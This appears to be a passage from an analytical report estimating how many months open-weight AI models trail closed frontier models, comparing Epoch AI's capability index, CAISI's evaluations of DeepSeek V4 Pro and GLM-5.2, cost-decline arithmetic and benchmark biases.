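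There is also disagreement about what the estimates measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that changing some of the statistical assumptions could move them by close to a factor of ten, and suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, not better algorithms. If some of that data was distilled from the leader's models, some of the apparently independent progress depends on the leader.

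Small followers may also gain less from algorithmic progress than the averages imply. Researchers at MIT's FutureTech group attribute most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations that help larger training runs more (*Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*).

### What a follower would pay

Take a model whose final training run cost the leader $100 million. If the cost of an equal model falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* months a follower pays:

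*cost = $100 million ÷ r^(t/12)*

Multiplying a factor of 1.3 for chips by 3 for methods gives a low rate of 3.9 a year. Using MIRI's 20 for methods instead gives a high rate of 26 a year.

| Months after the leader | Follower's cost at the low rate | Follower's cost at the high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $51 million | $20 million |
| 12 | $26 million | $3.8 million |
| 24 | $6.6 million | $150,000 |

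A follower with $10 million to spend on the run could afford it after 20 months at the low rate and after eight or nine months at the high rate. At the two ends of MIRI's interval, the wait would be 29 months or five months. A follower with $50 million would wait only six months at the low rate, so the lag depends on the follower's budget as well as the pace of research. The example leaves out experiments and failed attempts, which brought GPT-3's total cost to about four times that of the final run.

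The history of GPT-3 fits the low rate better. Over two years, the low rate implies a 15-fold fall in cost and the high rate a nearly 700-fold fall. Cottier estimates that the final training run for Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.7 million, about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, and attributes much of the saving to better chips. A more efficient training recipe, which DeepMind published in March 2022, too late for Meta to use, would have cut the cost by another factor of three, for a total of about 21. Pilz and colleagues note that the AI company Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3 after two years for a tenth of the cost. These examples all date from 2020 to 2022, and costs may have fallen faster since then.

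### The lags collected by the US government

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. A footnote gives estimates NTIA received from companies and research groups of the time between a closed model and an open one of similar performance. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. The company Unlearn.AI said six months to a year for OpenAI's models, and longer for specialised uses.

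Stability AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, argued that the lag was shrinking. By its count, the open model GPT-J took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Meta's Llama 2 took only about eight to rival GPT-3.5, and the open model Falcon-180B took about ten to exceed it. The 28-month figure is a poor starting point for a trend because OpenAI released GPT-2's weights in stages during 2019, long before GPT-J appeared. Nobody had to wait for GPT-J to get a model that good.

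Meta told NTIA that "it is not possible to generally estimate this timeframe" because developers have different business models and obtain the weights in different ways. A better reason is that the lag varied even for a single model, GPT-3, from 7 months for DeepMind to 18 for Google and 23 for researchers whom Meta approved. EleutherAI, which had itself run short of chips, said that the main obstacle for open models was funding, and that this obstacle could disappear "at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested asking developers directly about their models and release plans, but conceded that they might not want to answer.

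## How Epoch AI measures the lag of open models behind closed ones

Epoch AI scores hundreds of models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whereas the organisations that answered NTIA each chose which models to compare. Epoch AI then uses release dates to calculate how long ago the leading closed models reached the score of the best current open-weight model. In May 2026 it estimated an average lag of four months. A stricter rule for what counts as catching up gives six months from the same data. In that data, open models took more than eight months to match GPT-5, which is the lag that would have mattered to someone considering stealing that model.

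### Reading a lag off a timeline

Picture a chart with release dates along the bottom and scores up the side. One line traces the best score that any closed model has reached by each date, and another does the same for open-weight models. Both lines stay flat until a better model comes out and then jump. The lag of an open model is the horizontal distance from its release back to the point where the closed line first reached the same height:

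*lag = date on which the open model reached its score − first date on which a closed model reached that score*

The capability gap is the vertical distance between the two lines.

Measuring the gap in time is safer than measuring it in index points, because an index point has no natural size. Stretching the scale so that every difference doubled would double the capability gap but leave the lag unchanged, since the models would still rank in the same order. So when two indices give an open model different lags from the same release dates, they must differ in which closed models they rank at or above it.

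### How the ECI combines many tests

No single test can compare models across the whole period, because today's models get nearly full marks on tests that were hard for GPT-4, and GPT-4 would get almost nothing right on the tests that still separate today's models. The ECI links the easy tests to the hard ones through models that have been scored on both. Epoch AI set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and examiners use a similar one to compare pupils who sat different exams.

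Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, which sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted share of right answers is:

*predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the answers right. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones.

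Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a hard one 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If one model took only the easy test and got 73%, and another took only the hard test and got 27%, the two would get the same ECI score.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the progress between those two models, which came out nearly 14 months apart.

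Other models' scores can change whenever Epoch AI refits the index. In the October 2025 edition, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 144.2, about 6 points below GPT-5. By May 2026, o3's score had risen to 147.3, less than 3 points below GPT-5. Gaps measured in points are therefore not exactly comparable across editions.

### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag is 5.0 months.

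A small change in Kimi K2.6's score would change the answer a good deal:

| If Kimi K2.6 scored | First closed model at or above that score | Release date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150.0 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
| 151.6 (its actual score) | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| 153.5 | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 |
| 155.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 |

All four scores lie well inside Epoch AI's interval of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6. At the top of that interval, Kimi K2.6 would have outscored every closed model on sale that day.

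The table's range of zero to 8.4 months overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because it holds every other model's score fixed even though the models share much of their error. Gemini 3 Pro's interval, from 150.8 to 161.4, has almost the same lopsided shape as Kimi K2.6's, with nearly 8 points above the central score and about 3 below. This is probably because both scores depend on the same benchmarks, so a mistake about how hard those are moves both scores in the same direction. If Kimi K2.6's score should be 5 points higher, Gemini 3 Pro's probably should be too, and the lag would hardly change, because only an error in the difference between the two scores affects it.

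That error can still matter because the closed line rises in steps. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.94. GPT-5 was the first closed model to score at least that high, so the lag is 8.0 months. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, the first closed model to match it would have been Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been 4.6 months.

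### Four months or six

Epoch AI averages the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Averaging over days reduces the effect of the steps and counts the time between releases. By the simple reading used above, Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, was 5.7 months behind when it came out on 27 January. The lag had grown to 8.4 months by 19 April, and Kimi K2.6 cut it to 5.0 months the next day.

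The result depends heavily on how Epoch AI defines "significantly". Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, so that some results drop out and others count twice, and refits the whole index each time. Within each refit, it compares the open model with each past leader, which removes most of the error that the two share. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up, so a model that looks worse than a past leader in 94% of the refits still counts as its equal.

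This explains why the average lag Epoch AI reports is shorter than its average capability gap implies. The lag is four months and the gap is 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise in the best score at about 15 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point rise takes 6.4 months. Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The October 2025 figures have the same mismatch, with a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points, which would take 5.6 months at 15 points a year.

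The lag in months treats uncertainty in the open models' favour, whereas the gap in points does not. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six, close to the 6.4 months implied by the trend. Six months is the better central estimate. Four is roughly the shortest lag consistent with the data, and it depends on how noisy the data are. With more test results, the uncertainty would shrink, fewer past leaders would pass the 5% rule, and the published lag would rise towards six months even if no model had changed.

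Epoch AI says even this estimate may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and leading developers do not always release their best models, so those models have no score.

### Epoch AI's estimates since 2024

In 2024, before it had the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports a similar lag on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, where it took more than a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4.

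The three-month figure, published in October 2025, is an average over the period starting in January 2023, while the four-month figure from May 2026 covers only the first five months of 2026. The earlier period could easily include stretches when the lag was four months or longer, so the two figures are weak evidence that the lag has begun to grow.

Epoch AI's later estimates come from narrower tests. *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject, includes a September 2026 test in which models reasoned about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported results from a separate version of the ECI for computer security. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models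 from six to seven months earlier.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes this last result as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But the index measures only skill at computer security, and the six to seven months are the time since closed models first reached the level that GLM-5.3 has now matched. In October 2026, nobody could know how long open models would take to match Opus 5.5.

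Other measurements of the cyber lag are similar. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (four months older), and on longer attacks against simulated networks about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (seven months older). AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in earlier internal tests, so its results suggest that open models were catching up. The safety research firm Lyptus Research estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measured the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans. It estimated that this length had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could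 handle attacks about half as long as closed models could.

The general lag is four or six months depending on the rule used, so these figures do not clearly show that open models are weaker at hacking than at other things.

### Looking back and looking forward

All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader first reached the best follower's current level. The lags in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) are also backward-looking, since the website traces each record-setting open model back to the earliest closed model with the same score. A thief who steals the leader's newest model wants to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long followers will take to reach the leader's present level.

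The backward-looking lag can differ greatly from the time open models then take to catch up. When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the best open model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, at 145.8, a level that closed models had reached about four months earlier. A forecast based on that lag would have put an open equal of GPT-5 around December. The first open model to pass GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, in April 2026, after 8.4 months. Under the accounting in months introduced at the start of this reference, a thief who had copied GPT-5 on its release day, run it at once and had no other route to an equal model would have gained 8.4 months, about twice the backward-looking lag.

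If both lines rose steadily, the relation between the two lags would be simple:

*backward-looking lag = capability gap ÷ speed at which the leaders have been improving*

*forward-looking lag = capability gap ÷ speed at which the followers will improve*

If the gap is 8 points and leaders gain 15 points a year, the backward-looking lag is 6.4 months. Followers would reach the leaders' current score in 4.8 months if they gained 20 points a year, but in 9.6 months if they gained 10. In the case of GPT-5, followers gained slowly. Between the releases of Qwen3-235B in late July 2025 and Kimi K2.6, the best open score rose by less than 6 points, while the best closed score rose by about 10.

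Researchers can measure a forward-looking lag only once followers have caught up. An average over completed catch-ups therefore tends to understate the lag, because it leaves out the levels that no follower has reached yet, and those tend to take longest. Suppose the leader reaches four levels in months 0, 6, 12 and 18, and followers reach them in months 4, 12, 24 and 34. An average taken in month 20 includes only the first two catch-ups, of 4 and 6 months, and gives a lag of 5 months. The average over all four levels is 9.5 months.

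DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, appeared four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1-preview. On WeirdML's tasks, however, R1 had not caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models, so recording a lag of four months would understate it. An improved R1 in May 2025, more than eight months after o1-preview, still fell short of o1. A careful analyst would record o1 as "not yet matched" and keep it in the calculation, much as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Epoch AI's daily average avoids part of the problem, because a stalled follower's lag keeps growing.

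A developer's lead over its closest rival also differs from the lag of open models behind closed ones. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. But most of the models that overtook the leader were closed too, so, as with GPT-3, a thief that could not train its own model would have had to wait longer than the lead lasted for an open model to catch up.

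### Lags on other scales

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a different method to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. It fitted separate trends for closed and open models to measurements by METR, a research organisation that scores models by the length of task they complete half the time, the same measure that Lyptus applied to hacking. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, and that the length of task models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, 2026).

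At the closed models' pace, Mozilla's 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so open models could handle tasks about 57% as long. At their own faster pace, open models would need only 3.1 months to reach the closed models' present level. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within eleven months. That is hard to believe, and open models improved more slowly than closed ones on the ECI between July 2025 and April 2026. One of the two trends must partly reflect the choice of models or tests. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. According to Mozilla's announcement in July, an earlier edition put the "performance gap" at just 3%, but that is a difference in score, not a lag in months.

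Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) shows how extending such a trend can go wrong. In mid-2026, the company drew a straight line through the shrinking lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of many tests, and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured a lag of 93 days.

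Raschka used a different scale from the same company, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version, and he wanted one fixed scale for the whole period from May 2024. For each major open model, he counted the days between the release of its weights and the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score:

| Open model | Lag when the weights came out |
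|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Most of these lags fall between two and six months, with no obvious trend. Each is measured just after an open developer publishes a new model, so they are shorter than an average over all days would be. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

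A fixed scale also has drawbacks, because tests become outdated. The research firm SemiAnalysis defends using Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, despite its known flaws, because it was "truly one of the defining benchmarks of the reasoning era". Tests that suited the models of 2024 may be poor measures of those of 2026. The ECI deals with this by adding new tests and refitting, which changes old scores.

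The choice of scale can affect the measured lag more than any other choice. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V3, an open model released in December 2024, matched only Claude 3 Opus and was 9.8 months behind, the widest lag in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. On the October 2025 edition of the ECI, it scored 132.3. The first closed model to score higher was OpenAI's o1-preview or the smaller o1-mini, both released on 12 September 2024, so the lag was about three and a half months. The two indices rank DeepSeek V3 differently against the closed models released between March and September 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An estimate of the value of secrecy based on the Intelligence Index would therefore have used a lag nearly three times as long as one based on the ECI.

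### Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026

Raschka's scale alone gives at least three lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the end of 2026. Its score of 337 matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot launched the model as a service 53 days later, on 24 October, and published the weights after 64 days, on 4 November. By 3 December, no better open model had come out, and that level was 93 days old. The 64-day lag is the relevant one for a thief whose only alternative to stealing a model is downloading one, since the weights could not be downloaded before 4 November.

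By 3 December a newer leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. Its 31 extra points add nothing to the 93-day lag because no open model had reached that score. They will lengthen the measured lag only if open models are slow to match them. Tom's Hardware thinks they may be, and expects Chinese models to fall as much as nine months behind as chips become scarcer and distillation becomes harder.

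The gap looks much larger on the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and Fable 5.2 scores 65. That puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 28% below the leader, compared with 8% on the Progress Index. These percentages mean little because neither scale has a natural unit. The lag on the Intelligence Index would be longer than Raschka's only if a closed model older than Fable 5.1 also scored at least 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests again that autumn, and the additions, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up, did not favour Chinese models.

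Individual tests reveal differences that no rescaling can remove. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives a long list of results, some from Moonshot's own internal tests. These are from the others:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 65.7 | 57.9 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
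| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 96.1 |
| Program Bench (coding) | 31.5 | 53.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) | 39.4 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| ExploitGym (computer security) | 20.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical computer work, Kimi K3.1 Pro comes within a point of Opus 5.5 and beats the other two closed models. On HLE-Diamond, which tests hard academic knowledge, it trails all three by at least 15 points. GPQA Diamond barely separates the models because they all score near the top. An index will therefore place Kimi K3.1 Pro much closer to the leaders if it favors practical computer work over hard academic knowledge.

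When people used the models for their own work, the result fell in between. Agent Arena ranks models by how well they do in real sessions, using signs such as user complaints and failed commands. Based on more than 17,500 sessions, it ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

The newsletter Interconnects, whose author helps to build the open Olmo models, argues against averaging test results at all, since an average can "totally hide" one test with a very different result. An average is even less useful for estimating what a thief would gain, because that depends on what the thief wants the model to do. Someone who wanted a model for routine programming in November 2026 would have gained little by stealing Opus 5.5, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was free to download and about as good. Stealing GPT-6 Astra would have been more useful to someone who wanted to break into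 computers, since its score on ExploitGym was twice the 20.7 of the free alternative.

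## Why DeepSeek V4 Pro was placed anywhere from two to eight months behind

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model with open weights on 24 April 2026. By mid-June, estimates of its lag behind the leading closed models ranged from 2.2 to about 8 months. All were backward-looking lags for the same model, so the spread comes mostly from which tests each evaluator chose and how it ran them.

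### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, then eleven weeks old, on 21 tests. V4 Pro scored higher on 8 and lower on 13, but it trailed by less than two points on 8 of those 13. From these scores alone, a reader would estimate a lag of two or three months.

DeepSeek itself claimed less, writing that V4 Pro reasons better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but falls "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that it therefore trails the best models by about three to six months. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* called this framing unusual for a model launch. DeepSeek does not explain how it got the range. When V4 Pro launched, GPT-5.2 was four months old and GPT-5.4 less than two, so a model between them should be roughly two to four months behind.

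A test that DeepSeek built from its own engineers' work fits better with the upper half of the range. DeepSeek collected about 200 programming tasks from more than 50 engineers and kept 30. V4 Pro passed 67% of these and Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old, passed 70%, a difference of one task.

Outside experts mostly thought the lag was longer than the three to six months DeepSeek gave. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), two of the three fellows put the American lead at about seven months, but they were citing earlier estimates that V4 Pro seemed to fit, not making a separate measurement. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *DeepSeek V4* (2026), quoted DeepSeek's figure and added "we think it feels further".

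### The two-month figure

The shortest estimate comes from the tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. V4 Pro matched the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had come out 2.2 months earlier. No other open model on the tracker had a lag this short.

The index favours the kind of work Chinese developers have concentrated on. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general capability. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scaling01 finds a lag of about 1.5 months on this index and about 5.3 months on the ECI, though the ECI figure depends on a preliminary score that the analyst calculated from the first published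 results.

DeepSeek V3 showed the opposite pattern, with a longer lag on the Intelligence Index than on the ECI, so the two lags don't differ by a fixed number of months.

The lag can disappear on narrower tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Kimi K3's win over Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which means building the part of a web page that users see. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence found DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash only 3% below American models on the LiveBench tests, scoring 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. That 3% is a difference in capability and doesn't measure how many months behind DeepSeek was.

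### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and performed about as well as GPT-5.

CAISI combines its tests using item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams, with models as the pupils and tasks as the questions. The ECI is also based on this theory, but it uses each model's overall score on a benchmark and allows some benchmarks to separate models more sharply than others. CAISI uses results on individual questions and assumes that they all separate models equally sharply. Its evaluation of V4 Pro used data from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

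CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as V4 Pro, scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, Opus 4.6 should solve it about one time in four and GPT-5.5 about six times in ten.

The scores on the nine current tests, in per cent, show where V4 Pro lost ground:

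| Test | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 96 | 91 | 90 |
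| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and came within a point on a fifth. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek included in its own report. Those three tests account for most of the difference between DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's. ARC-AGI-2 matters most because CAISI weights the five domains equally and this was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together.

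Two of the three tests are held out, so developers should not have seen the questions. One is PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. It requires a model to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. For the other, ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used questions that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps "semi-private", meaning that a few outside parties may have seen them.

V4 Pro may be weaker at hacking and at long programming jobs, whether or not it has seen the questions. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and V4 Pro did about as badly there as on new questions, so unfamiliar questions may not fully explain its low scores. However, CAISI estimated the CTF-Archive-Diamond score from part of the test.

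At the average rate of American progress, the error CAISI gives for V4 Pro's score, plus or minus 28 points, would change the lag by only about two weeks. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American score rose by some 460 points in the eight and a half months up to GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. But American progress may have come in steps, in which case a slightly higher score could have cut the lag by months, as it would have for GLM-5.1 on the ECI.

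CAISI guards against this by fitting a straight line through the record-setting American models and another through the Chinese ones. The lines are also about eight months apart. scaling01 prefers trend lines for the same reason, although they can hide a real break in the trend. Trend lines put Kimi K3 further behind than a comparison with the nearest closed models does, at 2.9 months instead of 1.5 on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 instead of 5.3 on the ECI.

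### Objections to CAISI's figure

CAISI keeps PortBench private so that its questions stay out of training data, which means nobody outside CAISI can inspect it. When the evaluation came out, CAISI had also not yet published a full account of the test or of its statistical method. CAISI partly addresses these concerns by saying that it fixed its overall set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

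CAISI may also have a stake in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and contrasts the widening lag in CAISI's chart with a fairly steady one on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI had announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models under a headline about "shortcomings and risks", and warned of possible dangers to American national security. But the V4 Pro evaluation doesn't read like an attack, since CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

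CAISI's main table makes V4 Pro look worse than the lag alone would, because it compares V4 Pro with the brand-new GPT-5.5. The table also omits GPT-5, the model V4 Pro supposedly equals, so readers can't use it to check that match test by test. The choice of comparison models affects the eight-month estimate less than the impression, since the estimate depends on the match with GPT-5 and on the trend lines, not on GPT-5.5's lead.

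A tester can also get a low score by running a model badly. CAISI ran the published weights on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported result on GPQA Diamond. This is good evidence that the model was working properly, but weaker evidence that it was run well on tests where it acts as an agent, writing and running code over many steps. Results on those tests also depend on the software around the model.

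On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek lists 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI got 74% and 79%, a drop of more than six points for V4 Pro but less than two for Opus 4.6. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be low, probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limits. Token limits may hurt Chinese models more. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get basically the same result. Some of the eight months may therefore reflect inefficiency rather than a lack of ability, although inefficiency also matters to users who pay for tokens.

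### GLM-5.2 as a second reading

CAISI used nearly the same method two months later on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which makes the lag six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

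On CAISI's results, Chinese models went from matching GPT-5 to matching GPT-5.2 in under two months, while American developers had taken four. Some of that difference may come from a change in the tests. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a computer security test. On the seven tests outside computer security that both Chinese models took, their scores never differed by much more than two points, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench. V4 Pro might also have come out less than eight months behind if CAISI had used the July tests.

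Small differences in benchmark results can still move the overall score, because near 100% they change the odds of a correct answer a lot. GLM-5.2's 98.6% on OTIS-AIME represents about twice the odds of V4 Pro's 97.1%. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Using that prompt favored GLM-5.2, which counts against the suspicion that CAISI tries to make Chinese models look bad. The drop without it also shows how much a prompt's wording can affect scores.

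Other tests give GLM-5.2 an even wider range of lags than V4 Pro:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Level with GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's overall score | Level with GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | Behind | About 7 months |
| SimpleBench (trick questions that need common sense) | Behind | About 12 months |
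| Artificial Analysis's new exam of office work | Ahead of GPT-5.5, then two months old | None against GPT-5.5 |

The last three results are from Hindustan Times. WeirdML and SimpleBench keep their questions private, and Z.ai could not have trained for the office exam either, because Artificial Analysis published it only after GLM-5.2 was out. So a test that developers haven't seen does not always give a long lag.

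### A clock for every score

Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and a co-author compared public and private benchmarks directly. They collected about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, 9 public and 8 private. On each benchmark they set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to cross several thresholds, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open model to cross them, on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

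One open-model release can match several earlier results from leading models, each with a different lag. If V4 Pro had an official score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-2, it would have matched some results after five months and others after eight or nine. The study assigns each lag to the open model's release date and measures backward from there.

The public benchmarks gave a lag of four to six months, and the private ones gave eight to ten. In both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has been longer since, which supports CAISI's widening trend over the steady trend that The Decoder preferred. Excluding non-Chinese open models barely changed the results after mid-2024. Ihle told Hindustan Times that Chinese developers appear, perhaps unwittingly, to "teach to the test".

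The two researchers list several biases in their own data. Most of them make the lag look too long:

- Missing models can push either way. If a benchmark never tested the first closed model to reach a score, the clock starts late and the lag comes out too short. If it never tested the first open one, the clock stops late and the lag comes out too long. The second error is probably commoner, because most benchmarks test more closed models. The researchers threw out data points where a missing model would probably have changed the answer much. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make most of these judgements and overruled it in some cases, always to let a data point back in.
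- The winner's curse lengthens the lag. The first model over a mark has often had a lucky run, and the side with more models tested gets more chances of one. Suppose that every model's true score is 58%, the mark is 60% and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points. If a benchmark tests ten closed models and two open ones, at least one closed model will cross with a probability of about 95%, and at least one open model with a probability of only 44%.
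- Poor hosting also lengthens it, mainly on private benchmarks. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies that promise not to store data. Faults in those companies' set-ups can quietly lower the scores.
- Exposure of private questions lengthens it too, because closed developers had the better access. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC tests have passed through the services of closed developers. If this raised closed models' scores, their clocks started too early.

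The estimate of eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too high, but bad hosting can't explain CAISI's similar figure for V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the weights itself. The estimate from public benchmarks may instead be too low. If open developers train on published questions more than closed developers do, their models reach the benchmark scores early, which shortens the measured lag.

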